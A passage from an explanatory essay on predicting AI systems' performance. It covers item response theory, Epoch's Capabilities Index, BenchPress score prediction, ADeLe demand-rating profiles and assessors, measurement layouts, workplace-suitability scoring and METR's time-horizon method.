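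All these versions give each system a single ability. In the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on how many items a system solves, so systems A and B get the same ability and the same predicted success on four-digit sums. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo propose a separate measure, *generality*, for whether a system reliably solves the easy problems and fails only on the hard ones. In their example, a calculator that can multiply only even numbers is less general than an ordinary one that fails only when numbers are too long.

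### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Most developers publish only average scores, not results on individual items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each whole benchmark as if it were one item. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The estimated capability was 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 93% for GPT-5 and 28% for GPT-4o. With a slope of 1, the predictions are 66% and 44%.

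The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the fit unchanged, as does dividing them all by some number and multiplying every slope by it. They therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

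Epoch AI also converts the index back into expected scores on each benchmark. The same index value can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81. R² is the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. But the same scores were also used to estimate the capabilities and slopes, so this figure measures how well the formula fits known scores rather than how well it forecasts new ones.

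Ho and colleagues ran a better test, using the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. They related the logarithm of this length to capability for about 60% of the models and checked the relation on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used a single benchmark instead.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Someone choosing a model for one kind of work would therefore do better to use scores from that field. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160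 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

### Predicting missing scores

The most thorough recent attempt to predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken is by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which left more than three quarters of the table empty. Their method, BenchPress, fills the gaps in four steps:

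1. It converts percentages to log-odds.
2. It expresses each score in standard deviations from that benchmark's average.
3. It estimates each missing score from the model's general level and the benchmark's average, plus a correction. The correction comes from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, chosen to fit the known scores.
4. It converts the result back to a percentage.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's scores and predicted them from everything else, with a median error of 4.6 points. They also completed each benchmark's ranking with predicted scores. Among pairs of models at least five points apart, 92.1% were in the right order in the completed rankings. Including closer pairs reduced this to 83.8%.

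BenchPress also predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. When it was given five of the new model's own scores, the typical median error was 4.83 points, and with ten it was 2.57. Both figures understate the error because they count the scores given to BenchPress as predictions with zero error. If a model has 24 scores and BenchPress receives ten of them, ten of the 24 errors are automatically zero, and the median lies between the second and third smallest of the 14 real errors. The 4.6-point error from the first experiment is a better guide, since that experiment counted only hidden scores.

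Predictions with an error of under five points are accurate enough for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running, and running five tests costs much less than running 133. But predicting a score isn't quite the same as predicting performance on new kinds of problems. BenchPress could be checked only on published scores, and developers choose which scores to publish. It also needs other models' results on the target benchmark, so it can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on.

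*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) takes a neural network that has learned to complete artificial tables and applies it to four collections of benchmark scores, including the BenchPress one. The network needs no further training for each new table, but it too relies on earlier systems' results.

### Whether the common factor runs deep

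Correlated scores are evidence that success carries over from one test to another, even across differences in subject and format that no controlled experiment has isolated. How far this evidence applies to unfamiliar problems depends on why the scores are correlated. In an analysis published by Epoch AI, Burnham describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

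Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, but not the contingent one, a high general score would also be good evidence that a model can solve problems no developer has worked on. Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He suggests testing unusual abilities on uncontaminated benchmarks, but notes that outsiders can't tell which abilities are unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

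In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on four popular commonsense reasoning benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They also gave the models eight less common tests that should need similar background knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm, identifying a character's false beliefs and interpreting indirect requests.

Scores on the benchmarks predicted scores on only some of these tests. The clearest positive correlations were with False Beliefs, a test about characters' mistaken beliefs, and TRIP, a test about whether a series of physical events is plausible. Some correlations with a test of what speakers imply were negative. Typically, at most about one of the three best models on a commonsense benchmark was also among the three best on another test.

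Gevers and Daelemans also predicted each model family's results from those of the other five families. For False Beliefs, model size and scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense gave an R² of −0.28, and adding the commonsense scores raised it to as much as 0.48. For TRIP, adding them raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. The commonsense benchmarks therefore contained information that carried over to model families left out of the fit. But these benchmarks, including Social IQA, did not generally predict tests in their own area better than tests in other areas, which is hard to explain if each measures the ability it is named after.

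Correcting the benchmarks' faults did not help either. Researchers had already revised all four by removing or rewording bad questions. Three of the revisions ranked the models much as the originals did. The fourth, a rewording of WinoGrande, had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs, compared with 0.88 for the original.

None of the correlations remained statistically significant after the analysis controlled for size, family and the unrelated benchmarks. However, a sample of 23 models is too small to show that common sense contributes nothing beyond general ability. Some tests were also very short. One had 31 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to 18 points on each model's score, and errors of that size weaken any correlation. The models were fairly small, and many are now old. Still, the contrast with BenchPress suggests that scores on the well-known benchmarks that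 developers report predict each other better than they predict scores on obscure benchmarks.

### Objections to scales built from results

Voudouris and colleagues object that these scales depend on which systems the analyst includes. Four-digit sums are much harder than two-digit ones for systems like A, while the two are equally hard for systems like B, so the estimated difficulty of a four-digit sum depends on how many systems of each kind are in the data. But Voudouris and colleagues argue that a system's capability can't depend on which other systems someone tested.

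Fixing the scale to reference points, as Epoch does with two models, partly addresses this objection. If the same items were hard for all systems, adding new systems would change the estimates only by chance. Epoch reports that existing values may shift slightly when it adds data, which is tolerable for tracking progress. The objection is stronger for a system unlike the others, because its predicted scores depend on item difficulties that don't apply to it.

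The ADeLe Team, who promote a rival method based on rating the demands of each problem, point out that factor analysis also misses any ability that all the systems have or all lack, because it works from differences between systems. Suppose every model in a table can read typed numbers and none can read handwritten ones. A typed arithmetic test would produce no factor for reading, and every model would score zero on a handwritten one. An office with handwritten sums couldn't tell from the factors that the models would fail.

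Analysts can include more varied systems in these studies. Burnell and colleagues suggest removing parts of existing models and testing the altered versions, which might separate abilities that normally occur together. Older and weaker models would also add variety, but they would strengthen the general factor for the same reason that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. Analysts still cannot use existing systems to detect an ability that all of them lack.

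The ADeLe Team also finds the claim that language models have only one to three underlying abilities inconsistent with their known unevenness in performance. This objection is less convincing, because a general factor that explains 66% of the variance leaves a third of it for unevenness, and analysts who use only a benchmark's average score remove the unevenness within that benchmark from their data.

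The objection from Voudouris and colleagues that matters most for unseen problems is that most uses of item response theory on AI are circular, because they calculate an item's difficulty from the same failures that the difficulty is meant to explain. Two items can have the same difficulty score for different reasons, and nobody can use the score to write a new item of a chosen difficulty.

This circularity matters less for prediction. An item's difficulty can be estimated from earlier systems' results and used to predict how a new system will do, and the new system's actual result can then prove the prediction wrong, as in BenchPress's test on newly released models. But a six-digit sum that no system has tried has no difficulty estimate. Item response theory can therefore predict a new system's results on problems that earlier systems have tried, but in this form it can't predict results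 on a new kind of problem.

Voudouris and colleagues accept that this isn't a flaw in item response theory itself. One extension, the *linear logistic test model*, calculates an item's difficulty from its properties. Suppose results on shorter sums show that each extra digit adds one unit of difficulty, so that two-, three- and four-digit sums have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A system of ability 2 would solve 95%, 88% and 73% of them. Six-digit sums would have a difficulty of 3, and the predicted accuracy would be 27%. The prediction could be badly wrong if the fifth and sixth digits add more difficulty than the others did, or if carries matter more than length. But a tester can make it before any system has tried a six-digit sum, and can check it with a few dozen of them.

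## Demand profiles and the prediction of success on unseen tasks

A linear logistic test model needs ratings of each problem's demands before it can predict anything. The digits in a sum are easy to count, but it is harder to compare the sum with a legal question or a puzzle about who knows what in a story. ADeLe, which the ADeLe Team promotes, rates every problem on 18 kinds of demand and uses a system's results on the rated problems to predict its success on others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* and test it on 15 language models. Like Voudouris and colleagues, they want scales that don't depend on which systems happen to fail.

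### Eighteen scales from 0 to 5

Eleven of the scales concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, searching through text and understanding other people's minds. Five concern knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The remaining two are atypicality, which is how unlikely a similar task is to have appeared in public, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete the task.

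Zhou and colleagues call atypicality and volume "extraneous" because they make a problem harder without requiring more of any ability. If a tester marks ten easy sums as one item, for example, the item is hard because the chances of error accumulate. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will fail, which is 75 for a question with four options.

Each of the 18 scales has a *rubric* that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example problems at each level. In a classic test of social understanding, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this problem might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

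The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. Roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve a problem at level *l*, so level 4 means one in a thousand. More exactly, *l* is the lowest number for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who solves it. (The article has "highest", which can't be right, because a larger group is always more likely to include a solver.) Suppose one person in 200 can solve a problem. A random group of 100 has a 39% chance of including a solver and a group of 1,000 has a 99% chance, so the problem is at level 3.

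The levels are judgements based on the written descriptions. Nobody checked them by giving the problems to groups of people, and Zhou and colleagues leave a proper calibration to future work. They also want level 4 to mean twice the demand of level 2, which is a strong claim for ratings of this kind, but their main predictions don't rely on it because the prediction method uses only the order of the levels.

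### Rating 16,108 problems

The problems came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers at AI conferences in 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, rated each problem on each scale, producing almost 290,000 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 problems per scale, with three people rating each problem. They discussed any problem on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took the majority view. Agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random ratings.

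Even with that score, GPT-4o may often have been a level away from the consensus, because by the usual formula for this index, two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would score 0.83. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since Zhou and colleagues report that some of the hardest problems were beyond the raters' expertise and that some raters couldn't explain their own ratings afterwards.

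In a supplement to the article, Zhou and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o's and were about as useful for prediction. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model were moderately less useful.

The researchers started with 21,996 problems and removed more than a quarter. These were the problems that GPT-4o rated worst for a wrong answer key, subjectivity or ambiguity, and those where two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct. The results therefore apply to problems with clear right answers, which are probably rarer in ordinary work than in benchmarks.

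### From ratings to a response curve

A response curve shows how success changes with one demand, but every problem here has 18. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a slicing rule. For a given scale at level *l*, they keep the problems with exactly that level on the scale and no higher level on any other. Keeping only problems with a single demand would leave very few.

One medical question about a 58-year-old man requires level 5 for applied-science knowledge, level 4 for natural-science knowledge and at most level 3 for everything else. It counts towards the applied-science curve at level 5 but not towards the natural-science curve, because a system that failed it might have lacked the applied knowledge instead.

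The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates at the different levels:

chance of success at level *x* = 1/(1 + exp(*k*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *k* is the steepness of the curve and *b* is the system's *ability* on that scale, the level at which it solves half the problems. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, 3,785 problems passed the slicing rule for natural-science knowledge, and the curve gave an ability of 4.3. So the model solves somewhat more than half the problems at level 4 and somewhat fewer than half at level 5.

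In practice, the researchers report the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is ln(1 + exp(*kb*))/*k*. With *k* = 1 and *b* = 4.3, the area is 4.31, almost the same as *b*. The two differ more for very weak systems. The area can't be negative, but *b* is negative for a system that would fail more than half the problems even at level 0.

Llama 3.1 405B's average accuracy on those 3,785 problems was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 problems 500 times would reduce the average to below 40% but would not change the curve. A table of system A's results by number of digits has the same advantage over system A's average.

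The ability estimates also depend on which problems are used at each level, although they don't depend on which other systems are tested. A problem at level 4 for chemistry may need any level of logic from 0 to 4. If most of the chemistry problems in one collection also need difficult logic, a system with weak logic will seem to know less chemistry than it would in a collection that tests recall. Zhou and colleagues accept that their slicing rule makes the curves depend on how the demands are correlated.

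Another weakness concerns the ability estimates for the strongest systems, which still solve many of the problems at level 5. To make the fitted curve fall, the researchers add an artificial data point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit. Any ability estimate well above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

### One system and two problems

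DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a fairly small model that learned to reason at length from the output of a larger one. Zhou and colleagues compare its accuracy on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. The demand ratings plausibly explain these differences. The hard part of OlymMATH requires more reasoning than the easy part but is otherwise similar. GPQA requires less reasoning than either part but a lot of scientific knowledge.

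The model's abilities are 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for forming and applying abstract concepts. A typical GSM8K problem has levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. Problems in the hard part of OlymMATH have levels of about 4 and sometimes 5, so suppose that one of them has levels of 5, 5 and 4. The simplest way to predict success is to put each difference between ability and demand into an S-shaped function with a steepness of 1:

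| Scale | Ability | GSM8K problem | Hard olympiad problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | level 2: 92% | level 5: 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | level 1: 96% | level 5: 33% |
| Abstraction | 4.2 | level 0: 99% | level 4: 55% |
| Geometric mean | | 96% | 41% |

The geometric mean multiplies the three chances and takes the cube root. It gives more weight to a serious weakness than an ordinary average would, which makes sense if a system needs all three abilities at once. The prediction is in the right direction, but 41% is far above the model's actual 13.3% on the hard olympiad problems.

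The full formula in the supplement uses all 18 differences and adds a guessing term. Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds of average, and the predicted chances of success were typically wrong by 11 to 21 percentage points. The guessing term is one cause of these errors. It is zero when guessing never works, and in that case the formula could never predict more than 81% with the average that best separated successes from failures, even for a system whose abilities far exceed every demand.

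Zhou and colleagues also use profiles to argue that reducing this model's quantitative ability from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, while reducing it to 1 would affect it greatly. That follows from the curves, but they go too far in calling it a causal explanation, because nobody changed one demand while keeping the others fixed, and some demands usually rise together. Abstraction ratings correlate above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales, so when a system fails a problem that is high on all three, the ratings don't show which demand was responsible.

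### What the benchmarks contain

The ratings can also help users judge which of their own problems a benchmark resembles. Zhou and colleagues propose that a benchmark should include a wide range of levels on the scales it claims to measure, with an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, and should average below 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

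MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but it met the condition for a wide range on only one scale, finding details in a text. A high score may therefore be better evidence that a system can find the relevant numbers in a patient's notes than that it can do harder medical calculations. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, but a benchmark can't measure how well a system handles demanding calculations if it contains none.

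### Predicting individual answers

Zhou and colleagues use an *assessor*, a second model that estimates whether a given system will solve a given problem. Their assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might split problems by whether the logic level is at least 4, then by whether the question is multiple-choice, and so on until it reaches a group of similar problems. The assessor is trained on one system's past results. Its inputs are the 18 demand levels and the unguessability figure, without the text of the problem.

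The researchers compared it with two assessors that use the text. One is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to predict success from the question. The other is a random forest that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) averaged over the question. As a simpler baseline, they asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty on a single scale from 1 to 5.

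They tested each assessor on new problems from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of its training, and finally on whole benchmarks left out. The main measure is *AUROC*, the chance that an assessor ranks a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Brackets in the table show the calibration error in percentage points. If an assessor gives 100 problems an 80% chance each and the system solves 76, the error for that group is 4 points.

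| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (2) | 0.75 (4) |
| Question text, trained Llama model | 0.84 (4) | 0.79 (8) | 0.69 (12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3) | 0.74 (5) | 0.48 (11) |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 (0) | 0.70 (4) | 0.70 (9) |

These figures are averages over the 15 systems, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. The *Nature* article and an earlier version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), give the same rounded figures for the demand-based assessor. The earlier version also gives the figures for the text-based assessors on new benchmarks.

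A system's average accuracy would score 0.5 in every column, because it gives every problem the same chance of success. The demand-based assessor scores much higher, and its advantage over the text-based assessors grows as the problems become less familiar. Training it takes about 4 seconds per system, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model, but someone first has to pay for the ratings.

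An AUROC of 0.75 is still of limited use for deciding which individual problems to trust a system with. Suppose the assessor's scores for solved and failed problems follow two normal distributions with the same spread. A company that wanted to catch 90% of the system's failures in advance would also have to turn away 63% of the problems the system would have solved. With an AUROC of 0.84, it would turn away 45%.

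Some of the benchmarks treated as new also resembled others in the collection. The 20 benchmarks came from only nine papers, and several tested the same thing. For example, TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA are all meant to test reasoning about when events happened, so an assessor trained without TimeQA could still have learned from the other two. Prediction might be worse for problems unlike any in the collection.

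The embedding-based assessor ranked problems from new benchmarks worse than chance, possibly because of how the test was designed. Leaving out an easy benchmark makes the remaining ones harder on average, so an assessor that has learned nothing useful will predict lower success on the easy benchmark than on a hard one. If so, the test may also slightly understate how well the other assessors would do.

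### How many scales are needed

Using all 18 scales instead of a single difficulty rating raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only from 0.70 to 0.75 on new benchmarks. The gain on new benchmarks was larger for GPT-4o, from 0.73 to 0.83, while for the two largest DeepSeek models in the study the single rating did slightly better than the full set. Asking a language model how hard a question looks is therefore a serious alternative to the 18 scales when the only aim is to rank unfamiliar problems. The full set has a clearer advantage in calibration, with an error of 4 points instead of 9.

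Zhou and colleagues also tried smaller sets of ratings. Using six of the 19 gave an AUROC of 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as high as using all of them. The six included unguessability, logical reasoning, abstraction and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The researchers chose them by their importance across the whole collection, which may make the result look slightly better than if they had chosen them in advance. The most useful ratings also differed between model families, so a short list that works for one family may omit a rating that matters for another.

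An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks, although none of these describes what a system has to know or be able to do. Much of a system's success on these benchmarks is therefore predictable from features such as problem length and the number of answer options. The same three ratings reached only 0.64 on new benchmarks, which suggests that much of this predictability came from how particular benchmarks were written.

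### Why prediction gets worse on new benchmarks

One of the two main reasons Zhou and colleagues give for the drop is that the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands. ChemLLMBench, for instance, combines heavy demands for chemical knowledge with other demands in a way that most of the other benchmarks don't, so an assessor trained without it has few similar problems to learn from. Six levels on each of 18 scales give about 100 trillion possible combinations, and 16,108 problems can cover only a tiny fraction of them. If the researchers are right, adding problems with more varied combinations should bring the AUROC on new benchmarks closer to 0.84.

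The other reason is a shortage of very hard problems. If a strong system solves most problems at every level, its few failures give an assessor little information about which demands it can't meet.

This shortage doesn't fully explain a pattern in the results for individual systems. Between new tasks and new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.12 for the models that reason at length and by at most 0.06 for the rest. Yet some of the reasoning models failed plenty of problems. Here are two of them beside GPT-4o, from Zhou and colleagues:

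| System | Accuracy on all problems | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 56% | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The 7B model failed 44% of the problems, more than GPT-4o did, so its assessor had more failures to learn from, but the assessor's AUROC on new benchmarks was still much lower. Something else about reasoning models must make their failures harder to predict. They may fail for reasons the rubrics don't describe, such as losing track during a long calculation.

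It also seems unlikely that GPT-4o was more predictable just because it had produced the ratings. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3's ratings, AUROC on new benchmarks was still higher for GPT-4o (0.80) than for o1 (0.67).

This matters for current systems because the leading ones all reason at length. None of the 15 systems in the study is more recent than January 2025. The most accurate, o1, solved 84% of the collection. A current system would probably solve more, and its ability might exceed the highest level on many scales. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, that raters would use only for problems at the top of the present scale. Until somebody has rated enough such problems, these results are evidence that the approach can work, but they don't show how well it predicts the failures of today's systems.

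Some failures would remain unpredictable even with better ratings, because models' answers vary between runs and between wordings of the same question. Two wordings would usually get the same demand levels, so the assessor would predict the same chance of success for both.

### Scales written for people

The rubrics define difficulty by how many people could solve a problem, but a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a language model, and vice versa. This may be why NIST found GPQA's difficulty labels of so little use.

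*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which shares some authors with ADeLe, had already studied this mismatch. It found that problems that are easy for people tend to be easier for language models as well. But the models tested also made errors on very easy problems, and improving the models did not create a range of easy problems on which users could rely on them completely. The mismatch therefore has less to do with the average trend than with whether people can find a level of difficulty below which a system is safe to use.

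Rating each demand separately avoids part of this problem. The assessor is trained on the system's own results, so it doesn't rely on the system's abilities resembling a person's. If a model has extensive knowledge but weak spatial reasoning, the curves can show it. A rubric written for people is useful as long as problems at its higher levels are also harder for the system, even if the system's pattern of strengths is unlike any person's.

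For each of the 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues looked only at the problems on which that demand was the highest. Success fell as the demand rose on every scale except spatial and physical reasoning, though the relation was weak on a few others, including social understanding. The researchers attribute this to how few problems in the collection depended on these demands. They could be right, but the results would also fit if these rubrics don't capture what makes such problems hard for language models. A set of problems written to vary each of these demands would help to decide between the two explanations.

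A rubric can't account for a demand that nobody thought to include. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scales leave out images and robotics and don't properly cover navigation. ADeLe would give a typed sum and a handwritten copy of it the same demand levels, so the assessor would predict the same success on both, even for a system that often misreads handwriting. Unlike factor analysis, though, ADeLe lets testers add a scale for reading handwriting before any of the systems can read it.

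### Inferring abilities from a hand-built model

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues introduced *measurement layouts*, an older method that also compares abilities with demands, in *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation* (2023). Experts write down how they think a task's demands combine with a system's abilities to produce success or failure, instead of letting a random forest find patterns. Zhou and colleagues explain that the method then uses Bayesian inference to work out which abilities are most likely, given the system's results.

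Consider an agent that has to find food in a maze. Suppose it has either good vision and poor memory or the reverse, and we initially consider these equally likely. A good ability gives it a 90% chance on tasks that depend on that ability, and a poor one gives it a 20% chance. If the agent then passes two tasks that depend on vision, the probability that it is the one with good vision rises to:

0.9²/(0.9² + 0.2²) = 95%

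The prediction for a memory task weights both possibilities by their probability, which gives 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 23%, even though the agent has never tried such a task. A full measurement layout does the same with many possible levels of each ability. It also includes the uncertainty of each estimate, so a tester can see when two explanations fit the results equally well and choose a new task to distinguish them.

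We could make the prediction about memory only because we assumed at the start that an agent with good vision would have poor memory. If the two abilities had been unrelated, success on the vision tasks would have left the prediction for memory at 55%. A measurement layout can make predictions further beyond the tested problems than an assessor with no such model, but only if the experts' assumptions are right.

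Earlier layouts covered narrow sets of abilities, such as vision and navigation. Zhou and colleagues also object that the method depends on experts to build each model and rate the items. ADeLe's random forest works without a theory of how demands combine, but it needs thousands of results from each system. The two approaches could be used together, with a language model rating the items and an expert's model combining the ratings.

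### Matching profiles to jobs

An organisation that wants to use AI needs ratings of its own tasks as well as of benchmark problems. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that predictable failures can be more useful to it than a slightly higher average score. For example, systems A and B from the toy benchmark both get 30 of the 300 sums wrong, but 28 of A's errors are on four-digit sums, while B makes 10 errors at each length. If a clerk rechecks all the four-digit sums and corrects the mistakes, 2 errors remain with A and 20 with B.

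Prunty and colleagues used ADeLe's rating method with a different set of 18 capabilities, chosen for their relevance to work. These include kinds of memory, control of attention, understanding of objects and space, and communication with other people. They estimated profiles for six AI systems and checked the method on artificial agents whose capabilities they already knew.

To match systems to jobs, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability was for their work, then used the answers to weight each system's capabilities and produce a suitability score. Rating a sample of each job's tasks on the same scales would be more direct, but it is rarely practical because few organisations have a collection of suitable tasks, and employees don't have time to rate everything they do on 18 scales.

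However, an ability's importance to a job is different from the level the job requires. Suppose a job depends 80% on reasoning and 20% on understanding colleagues. A system with levels of 4.5 and 1 on these would have a weighted average of 3.8, and a system with 3.5 on both would have 3.5. If the job regularly requires level 3 for understanding colleagues, the first system will often fail at it despite its higher average, and its strength in reasoning won't help.

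Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the scores only to choose which uses to try first. They also found that different kinds of work relied on a similar core of capabilities. If employees give similar weights to most activities, the scores will tend to rank the systems in much the same order for all of them, and an organisation will learn less about which tasks to give to which system. The organisation still has to try a system on a sample of a job's tasks to learn whether it meets the level that job requires.

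## Task length as the measured property: METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates tasks only by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. ADeLe's volume scale also rises with this time, but volume is one of many demands that ADeLe rates. METR's response curve has task time, in minutes and hours, on its horizontal axis, so anyone who knows roughly how long a job takes can place it on the curve.

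*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method and defined a system's *50% time horizon* as the length of task that it completes half of the time. Length always means the time a person would take, and the systems usually finish several times faster. The work must also be hard to split up, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

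### Timing the tasks

The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

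Leaving out failed attempts tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A task's length also depends on who is timed doing it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to two hours of work by a capable newcomer, which someone who knows the code might finish in 7 to 24 minutes. That range is rough because it comes from only four issues.

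### The curve and its 50% point

Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each system's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the system's horizon, β is the slope per doubling of length, and σ is the same function as in the Rasch model. METR sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of its length instead of estimating it from the systems' own failures, as the Rasch model does. This avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues object to, and one system's horizon doesn't depend on which others METR tested.

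Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.7. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(−1.4), or 20%. A fifteen-minute task is two doublings shorter, which gives 80%, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a slope of 0.7, the 99% horizon would be 38 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

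Task length is a better guide to a system's average success than to whether it will solve a particular task, so the chance of success on a task at the system's 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 systems. If success depended only on length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

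### From two seconds to 27 hours

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The shorter doubling time raises the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 10.

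METR's time-horizon estimates have become less precise as horizons have grown. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon is easiest to estimate when a system solves some tasks and fails others at lengths both above and below it, but METR had few tasks long enough for the leading systems to fail. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

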